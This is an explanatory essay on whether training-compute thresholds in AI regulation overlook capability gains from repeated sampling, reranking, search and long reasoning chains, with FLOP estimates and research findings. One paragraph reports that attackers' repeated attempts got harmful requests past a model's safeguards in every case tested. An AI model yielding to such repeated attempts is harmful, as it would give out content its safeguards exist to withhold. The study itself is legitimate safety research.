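# Do Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation Miss Capability Gains from Repeated Sampling?

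## Training compute, inference compute and the question about thresholds

A training-compute threshold in a law on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set amount of computation. A developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and several US texts set it at 10^26. Both figures cover only training, but running a model also takes computation. A user can ask a question once, or ask it a thousand times and keep the best answer, which uses more computation and gives a better result on many tasks. Critics of the thresholds argue that laws written around training therefore miss part of what a model can do.

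### What there is to count

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP measure a total, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

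A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training follows, with less data and more varied methods. Developers may train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), or have it produce answers, score them, and shift the parameters towards the answers that scored well (reinforcement learning). During post-training, reasoning models learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps. The parameters stay fixed in deployment. The model generates one token, the software appends it to the text, and the computation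 runs again for the next.

Nearly all the work in these stages is matrix multiplication, and this makes it countable. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP for a forward pass, the run from input to prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. *CWM* (2025), a technical report from Meta on a model for computer code, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one: the program must compute the effect of the layer's inputs as well as that of its parameters. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N per training token, the figure that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used for their estimates. Two approximations follow:

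- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both formulas leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that attention increases compute by a fraction equal to the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, that is 2% at 2,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else together, so for very long chains of reasoning the simple inference formula can give half the true figure.

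Someone who does not know a model's parameter count can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, does this on its methods page, *Estimation*, for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI had reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

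The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Outsiders' estimates are less reliable when developers disclose little. Epoch AI puts its 90% range at a factor of three either way for well-documented models, and at a factor of 31 for cases such as GPT-4, where it had to rely on secondhand reports about hardware and training time.

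### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a user who wants an answer of 2,000 tokens.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating one answer | 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Generating 10,000 answers | 10,000 × 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^18 |

On a single A100 at peak speed, one answer would take about a second, 10,000 answers two and a half hours, and the training run about 640 years. Drawing 10,000 answers raises the inference compute for a task by a factor of 10,000 but still uses less than a millionth of the training compute. Adding it to the training total would turn 6.3 × 10^24 into 6.3000028 × 10^24. A legislator therefore could not make a threshold reflect repeated sampling by adding the samples' compute to the training total.

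Inference compute can exceed training compute when it is added up across all users. Setting the two formulas equal shows that this happens once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which here is 45 trillion tokens, or 22.5 billion answers. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would reach that point in about seven months. But that total measures only overall use, so it would be the same whether users asked 22.5 billion different questions or made 10,000 attempts at each of 2.25 million hard ones.

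Real models can fall close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so only part of the network, 49 billion parameters, is active for any given token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only these active parameters, since the others perform no operations. On that basis, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times the threshold.

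The lower figure excludes post-training and attention, so it is not enough to determine whether V4-Pro falls above or below the threshold. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives the same factor-of-six formula alongside the hardware method and accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%.

### Where training ends

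Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Heim and Koessler accordingly advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually came to about 1% of pre-training compute, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden.

That advice is now out of date. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They would count every operation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model. The Epoch AI article reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That growth has to slow once reasoning training takes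 up most of the training compute, but by then a count of pre-training alone would leave out most of the total.

A FLOP of post-training can also improve a model more than a FLOP of pre-training. The same article compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The additional training likely used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. The comparison is loose because OpenAI has not published which model o1-high was built on or how much training compute was used. o1-high also writes much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from inference compute used after release.

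Training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers before they can be scored, and generating them is inference. This can take far more compute than the learning that follows. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move afterwards took 10^11. Because this search helps produce the model, it counts as training compute. If a customer runs the same search on the finished model, that search doesn't count, because it doesn't help produce anything the developer releases. The dispute over thresholds is about this later use of compute.

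### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted a figure that would be available before a model's release. Training compute meets that need because a developer has to plan a run that uses thousands of chips for months, and can use the formula to calculate its compute before it starts. Outsiders can check the figure against hardware and cloud records without seeing the model's design, but this depends heavily on access to those records, which is why estimates for undisclosed models have wide error ranges.

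Training compute has also tracked capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with some of their trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. By their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss have tended to perform better on practical tasks, which makes more kinds of harm possible. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imperfect, so they want a threshold to serve only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They also estimate that, at 2024 prices and on optimistic assumptions about chip rental, the computation for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold at that level exempts most small firms and university groups.

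The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which was higher than any known training run at the time. President Trump revoked the order, but later US texts have kept the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027.

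### Three meanings of "miss"

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a smaller gain, with repeated sampling and longer reasoning letting a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. Neither figure was measured. Ord bases his on a rule of thumb about how inference compute trades against training compute, and he warns that with many techniques, further samples eventually stop helping.

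Even if the figures were right, "miss" could mean that the law does not count the extra computation, that it does not classify the model whose capability has risen, or that it does not require anyone to test the raised capability. A law can fail in one of these ways but not another. The 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example illustrates this when a user draws 10,000 answers from it and keeps the best.

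If the legal definition counts only compute used before the model's release, it excludes the user's 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and classified all three as not addressing inference. For a single task, the omission hardly matters by itself, because including the samples would change the total only in the seventh digit.

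At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the model falls below both thresholds for legal classification, however well it performs with 10,000 attempts. Whether this is a serious gap depends on how much the extra attempts add to its capability and whether the regulator has another way to bring it under the stricter rules. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act provides one by also allowing classification on the basis of an official assessment, even for a model that does not exceed the compute threshold.

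Tests can understate a model's capability whether the model is above or below a training-compute threshold. The AI Act clearly covers a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, for example. But if its evaluators draw one answer per question and a customer later draws 10,000, the tested capability may be lower than what the customer gets. Heim and Koessler argue that a comprehensive evaluation should apply post-training enhancements and bring out as much of the model's capability as possible. A law could require evaluators to do this, and even specify the number of attempts per question, without measuring inference compute.

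## How repeated sampling, reranking and search work

The benefit of having a model attempt a problem 10,000 times depends on how the software produces the attempts and how it turns them into a single answer. The simplest approach generates complete answers separately and then chooses one. Other approaches score answers while the model is still generating them, or use all the extra compute on one long answer.

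### Independent samples and majority voting

At each step of an answer, the software picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Always picking the most probable token would give nearly the same answer on every run, so repeated sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that for an early OpenAI programming model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 worked best for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature helps with many attempts because near-copies of one program add little to the chance that at least one is correct.

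Majority voting takes less compute than other ways of choosing among the samples. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompt a model to reason step by step, sample many solutions (40 in their main experiments), and return the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning behind it. They expect correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, and incorrect ones to reach a variety of answers.

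If the right answer turns up in 30% of samples and no wrong answer turns up in more than 20%, a vote over enough samples will almost always be right, even though a single sample is wrong 70% of the time. But if the right answer turns up in 1% of samples and some wrong answer in 5%, drawing more samples only makes a wrong result more likely. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

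### Best-of-N with a verifier

Reranking, or best-of-N, replaces the vote with a score, so a correct answer can win even if it appears in only a few samples. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built such a system at OpenAI for grade-school mathematics. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions, the second scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

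*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training the verifier takes about 0.05% of the original training compute, but that using the system multiplies inference compute by about 200 because it has to generate and score 100 solutions.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) combine scoring with voting by adding up the scores of all samples that share a final answer. Chen and colleagues tried selecting without a verifier. They took the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model itself, which did better than picking at random.

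A verifier can also accept or reject each answer separately, as a test suite does with a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this from ranking because the software can keep sampling until an answer passes, with no fixed N.

### Search over partial answers

Best-of-N pays for a complete answer even when the first line contains a fatal mistake. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, measured how often this happens in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first of three steps. Search avoids some of this waste by scoring unfinished answers and continuing only from the promising ones. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, their method runs as follows:

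1. The model proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The same model rates, three times for each proposal, whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24: "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The software keeps the five best proposals and drops the rest.
4. The model proposes next steps from each of the five, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The cycle repeats until a branch reaches 4 × 6 = 24.

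This is breadth-first search. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch to its end and backs up whenever the rating falls too low.

Beam search keeps the number of partial answers constant. In Snell and colleagues' version, with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps and a scoring model keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. The scoring model is trained to estimate, from an unfinished solution, how likely the model is to finish it correctly. Lookahead search improves that estimate by letting the model write a few steps further before the solution is scored. Looking three steps ahead takes four times the compute.

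Search depends more on its scores than best-of-N does. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once the software has dropped every partial answer that leads to a correct solution, more compute cannot recover that solution. Dropping a partial answer is safe only if the check proves that it cannot succeed, and learned scores seldom prove this.

### One long chain of reasoning

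A model can also use the extra compute on a single answer. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and can use them to check a step, abandon an approach or start again. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from which DeepSeek developed R1, learned to do this through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. Its answers grew longer during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where it reconsiders. Researchers disagree about why long chains of reasoning help. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes the dominant belief, that models use the extra text to verify and revise their steps, but also cites findings that overlong chains add redundancy and errors.

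The software can lengthen a chain from outside by blocking the token that would end it, or by asking the model to criticise its answer and revise it. Revision can turn right answers into wrong ones as well as the reverse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the net change in accuracy as

(1 − p) × r − p × d

where p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. With r = 20% and d = 10%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains two percentage points and a model that starts at 80% loses four.

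### Mixed methods and tools

Real systems often combine these methods. Snell and colleagues run several chains of revisions in parallel, select the best answer from each chain, and then choose among those answers. Cobbe and colleagues let the highest-scoring solutions vote. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) classify Tree of Thoughts as a hybrid because it extends a line of reasoning and also runs several in parallel. A single sample can also involve many steps. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models on bugs in real software projects. Each sample was an entire session in which the model read and edited files, and they ran up to 250 sessions per bug.

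Tools such as a calculator or web browser give a model operations and information it lacks, while repeated sampling takes more draws from what the model can already produce. Davidson and colleagues categorize the two separately but note that their categories often overlap. For example, a test suite is a tool if the model runs it while writing a program, and a verifier if the software runs it afterwards to choose among finished programs. When a system uses both tools and repeated attempts, its total gain does not show how much came from the attempts.

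### Coverage on one task

Let p be the probability that a single sample is right. The probability that k independent samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is right, known as coverage or pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a probability p = 0.01 of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 10% with ten samples, 63% with a hundred, 95% with three hundred, and 99.996% with a thousand. Some runs of a hundred contain two or three right answers and others contain none, so a hundred samples do not guarantee success. For any small p, about 1/p samples give a 63% chance and 3/p give 95%. These figures assume the samples are independent, which holds for separate samples from the same prompt but not for successive revisions of one answer.

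In practice, evaluators do not know p and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to draw n samples, count the c right ones, and put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased result. For a task with p = 0.01 and n = 200, the estimate of pass@100 would average about 55% over many repetitions of the test, when the true value is 63%. Their unbiased estimator is

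pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. If 2 of 200 samples are right, for example, about 25% of the possible groups of 100 miss both, so the estimate is 75%. A single estimate can be some way off, as this one is if p is really 0.01, but over many repetitions the average comes out at the true 63%.

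### Coverage over many tasks

The tasks in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with three programming problems on which one model's success rates per sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table applies the formula to these rates and adds a fourth task that the model can never solve.

| Samples | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | p = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
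| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 0% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

A single task with a success rate of 27% would reach 96% coverage after ten samples, but the average over these four tasks reaches only 47%. The first few samples usually solve the easy tasks, so later samples raise coverage only on the hard ones. The average can't exceed 75% because no sample solves the fourth task.

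Evaluators can rarely show that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. But sampling software often discards improbable tokens before it draws, which can make a right answer impossible to produce. An evaluator could see only failures whether p is zero or merely tiny. If p is one in 100,000, 10,000 attempts have a 90% chance of all failing, but a million attempts would almost certainly include a success. A test at one inference budget therefore cannot rule out success at a much larger one.

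The spread of p also explains a regularity in the data. On each task, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with k. Over a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues found much slower progress, close to a power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in samples cuts that share by the same factor.

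Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show why the share of unsolved tasks can fall slowly with more samples even though the chance of failing any one task falls fast. Let p be the model's success rate on a task in a single sample. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved a task whose p is far above 1/k and almost certainly not solved one whose p is far below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share would be about 1/k, and ten times as many samples would leave a tenth of the failures. If success rates are concentrated near zero, with a density proportional to p^(b−1) for some b between 0 and 1, the unsolved share falls only as k^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many samples would leave about half of the failures.

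Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage implies this kind of crowding near zero. They tested the relation on 128 competition mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests, which attackers repeatedly tried to get past models' safeguards. With one model, Llama 3 8B, every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts. None of the requests formed a very hard group for this model, and its curve rose faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

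### Picking the right answer

Coverage means only that a right answer is somewhere among the samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle, a perfect judge with access to the tests, picks the best of k. Users without such a judge get less. Yang and colleagues express this as a product:

final success = coverage × probability of picking a right answer when there is one

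The second factor can differ widely for the same samples. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing submissions from the same sets of programs, which five models had written. They got 453 correct submissions out of 500 when they chose by running each task's public examples, and 376 when the model that had written the programs judged them. Part of that gap came from cases in which the judge returned no usable choice.

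The second factor can also fall as coverage rises, because the right answers that only appear after thousands of samples are rare among them. Take the task with p = 0.01 again, and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 samples, 100 are right and pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of them pass too. So 100 of the 595 accepted answers are right, or 17%. With 100 samples, the expected numbers are one right answer and about five wrong ones, which is the same proportion, and with a million samples it would still be 17%. In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is

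p / (p + f × (1 − p))

where f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The number of samples does not appear in it.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted, per 10,000 samples | Wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 samples | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100% |

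If a model is right 1% of the time and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, a user who samples until an answer passes will stop after about 17 samples on average, and the accepted answer will be wrong five times out of six. With the same verifier, a model that is right 20% of the time does much better, and 83% of its accepted answers are right. To be useful on a task, a verifier must therefore accept wrong answers less often than the model gets the task right, which is a stricter requirement on harder tasks. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that if a strong model's single answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of samples.

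Every way around this limit requires additional information. A second verifier that also accepted 5% of wrong answers, but whose errors were independent of the first's, would raise the share of right answers from 17% to 80%. Running the same tests again would not help, because the same wrong answers would pass. A vote among the accepted answers helps if the right ones agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. Rejecting right answers is a smaller problem. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the user has to draw twice as many samples.

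### Which tasks have good verifiers

Formal mathematics comes closest to ideal verification. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language and accepts only valid proofs, with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to find one. Solutions to many puzzles are also easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm that (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

Tests for computer programs are easy to run but incomplete. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has fewer than eight tests per problem on average, so a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming contest problems rejected solutions listed as correct. In a set of real software bugs, 11.3% of the test suites gave inconsistent results on the same code.

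Benchmarks of mathematics problems with numerical answers come with an answer key, which users generally don't have. The key checks only the final answer, so correct answers reached by faulty reasoning still pass. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that these false positives persist however many samples the model draws.

Essays, plans and advice have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge them. People are slow and expensive, and Hariri and colleagues note that model judges favour answers based on their length or position in the list.

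Some tasks do not allow repeated attempts. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot discard that attempt and try again, so Yang and colleagues had their agents compare several plans and carry out only one. Repeated attempts become possible if someone can copy the environment. An attacker can try thousands of exploits against a private copy of a program and immediately see which ones work, whereas each check of a laboratory procedure takes materials and often days of work.

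## How much capability the extra samples add

SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 bugs from real software projects. In 2024, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. When Brown and colleagues gave it 250 independent attempts per bug, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the bugs. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with a single attempt.

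With five attempts, the weaker model outperformed either stronger model working alone. The table compares all three models in the same software framework, at 2024 prices.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Cost for all 300 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The weaker model was cheaper than Claude at five attempts per bug. At the same price per attempt, the 250 attempts per bug that got it to 56% would cost about $540, more than ten times as much as Claude.

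Every attempt started fresh from the same prompt, so the whole gain came from independent samples. Using tests to pick out the successful attempts is less realistic, because a developer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. Stroebl and colleagues point out that human-written tests are rarely available in real use.

Small models gained by the largest factors. On programming contest problems, Google's Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a 300-fold increase. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with short final answers. Yet no Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Luck probably explains part of the contrast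 too, since a short number is much easier to guess than a working program.

More samples from a small model can also be a better use of inference compute than fewer samples from a large one. At equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems. On programming contest problems, the larger model was almost always better.

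### What remains without a perfect judge

Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of MATH problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the correct answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, scores from a separately trained model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

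Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers, from an easier set of school mathematics problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. This suggests that the right answers were not just lucky guesses, and that a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect.

The same experiments also used such a verifier, the proof checker Lean, on 130 MATH problems restated in its language. With enough independent samples, Llama 3 8B proved more of these problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt, and Lean confirmed every proof. Anyone who can state a problem in Lean can use the same checker, so this gain would carry over to real use.

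Program tests are less reliable than an answer key for picking out correct samples, but more reliable than a vote among the samples. Stroebl and colleagues measured how much the tests' errors matter on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs, then used the thorough tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

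Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling against the original tests would have given lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The accepted but faulty programs were also less readable, breaking the prompt's naming and commenting rules more often.

A faulty program that passes its tests can do damage, so Stroebl and colleagues penalized such programs in their scoring. A correct program earned one point, a faulty one that passed lost between zero and eight points, and a task with no accepted program scored zero. With a four-point penalty, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The best number of attempts at that penalty was five or fewer for all four models. Further attempts lowered the score because the model had already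 solved the easy tasks, and most newly accepted programs were for hard tasks, where faulty programs were more common. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

These numbers depend on the tests and the models. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. With some models, acceptances of faulty programs rose slowly enough that making many more attempts was worthwhile when errors did little harm. The models also worked on short programs and could not revise a program after it had passed, though revision might have removed some of the faults.

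### Matching the method to the difficulty

Snell and colleagues asked which method makes the best use of a fixed inference budget. They sorted 500 MATH questions into five levels by how often a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, got them right in 2,048 samples. At each level, they then tested the model with best-of-N, search over partial answers, and repeated revision.

On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew from 4 to 256 answers. It had started to exploit errors in the scoring model, and some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

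Revision also worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. The revising model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among all the versions instead of returning the last. Snell and colleagues used the best mix for each difficulty level and beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per question that they used to measure difficulty.

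Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once, giving both the same total compute for training and inference. The small model took less compute to train, so it could use the difference to answer questions. The fewer tokens the models generate in use, the more extra compute the small model has for each answer. If they generate 0.16 tokens for every token of training data, the formula in the paper allows the small model about 258 times its usual inference compute. If they generate 22, it allows only about 16 times.

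The small model did better on easy and medium questions when the models got little use, but the larger model did better on the hardest questions and often under heavy use. The gains came from search and revision as well as independent samples. The learned scorer needs no answer key, so it could work in practice, but Snell and colleagues had to train both the scorer and the revising model for these problems. The comparison with the larger model also used the answer key to sort questions by difficulty.

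*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a much larger effect on the same 500 questions, where a 1-billion-parameter model outscored one with 405 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those questions and on AIME24, a harder mathematics competition. These results required using the best method for each combination of model, scorer and difficulty, and that method varied greatly. They show how much tuning can improve a small model's performance on competition mathematics, but are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

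### Whether sampling reveals ability or adds it

Because a model's parameters stay fixed between attempts, independent sampling can only reveal what the model was already able to produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this property to examine reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers, and gave both versions up to hundreds of attempts, and in some tests more than a thousand. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

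The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run that Yue and colleagues followed step by step, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

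The training had made success more reliable on problems that the original model could sometimes solve, but the trained model no longer solved some problems that the original solved only rarely. On AIME24, nearly every problem the trained model solved was one the original also solved at least once. In a calculation that covered only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the original model was already likely to write solutions like the trained model's.

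Lucky guesses could have inflated the original model's coverage, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On a school mathematics set, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME24, the counts were five of six for the original model and four of six for the trained one. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature so that its answers varied as much as the original's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower than the original's.

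By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's coverage at every number of attempts. So training can extend what a model can produce, at least when the training data contain solutions the model would not have generated itself.

The main objection to generalizing from this result is that the training runs were modest, with small models and mostly standard mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the original. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against their view, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original capacity if it follows a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training tasks. If that is right, the earlier result reflects particular ways of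 training, not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

A second objection is that coverage at a very large number of attempts is a poor measure of a model's "ability", since unlimited attempts would eventually solve almost any problem. Yue and colleagues reply that the numbers of attempts they used were within practical reach. But a solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it, so training that raises the chance to one in two makes a real difference to everyone else.

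Independent sampling therefore adds no new ability to the model, but it lets a user with a verifier and a budget accomplish more. This matters for regulation because an evaluator with the same verifier and budget could find out before release what such a user could accomplish. Search and longer reasoning are harder to classify because each step changes the text that the model continues from, and when the model runs a program and reads the error message, it also gets information that was not in its parameters.

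### Longer runs on current models

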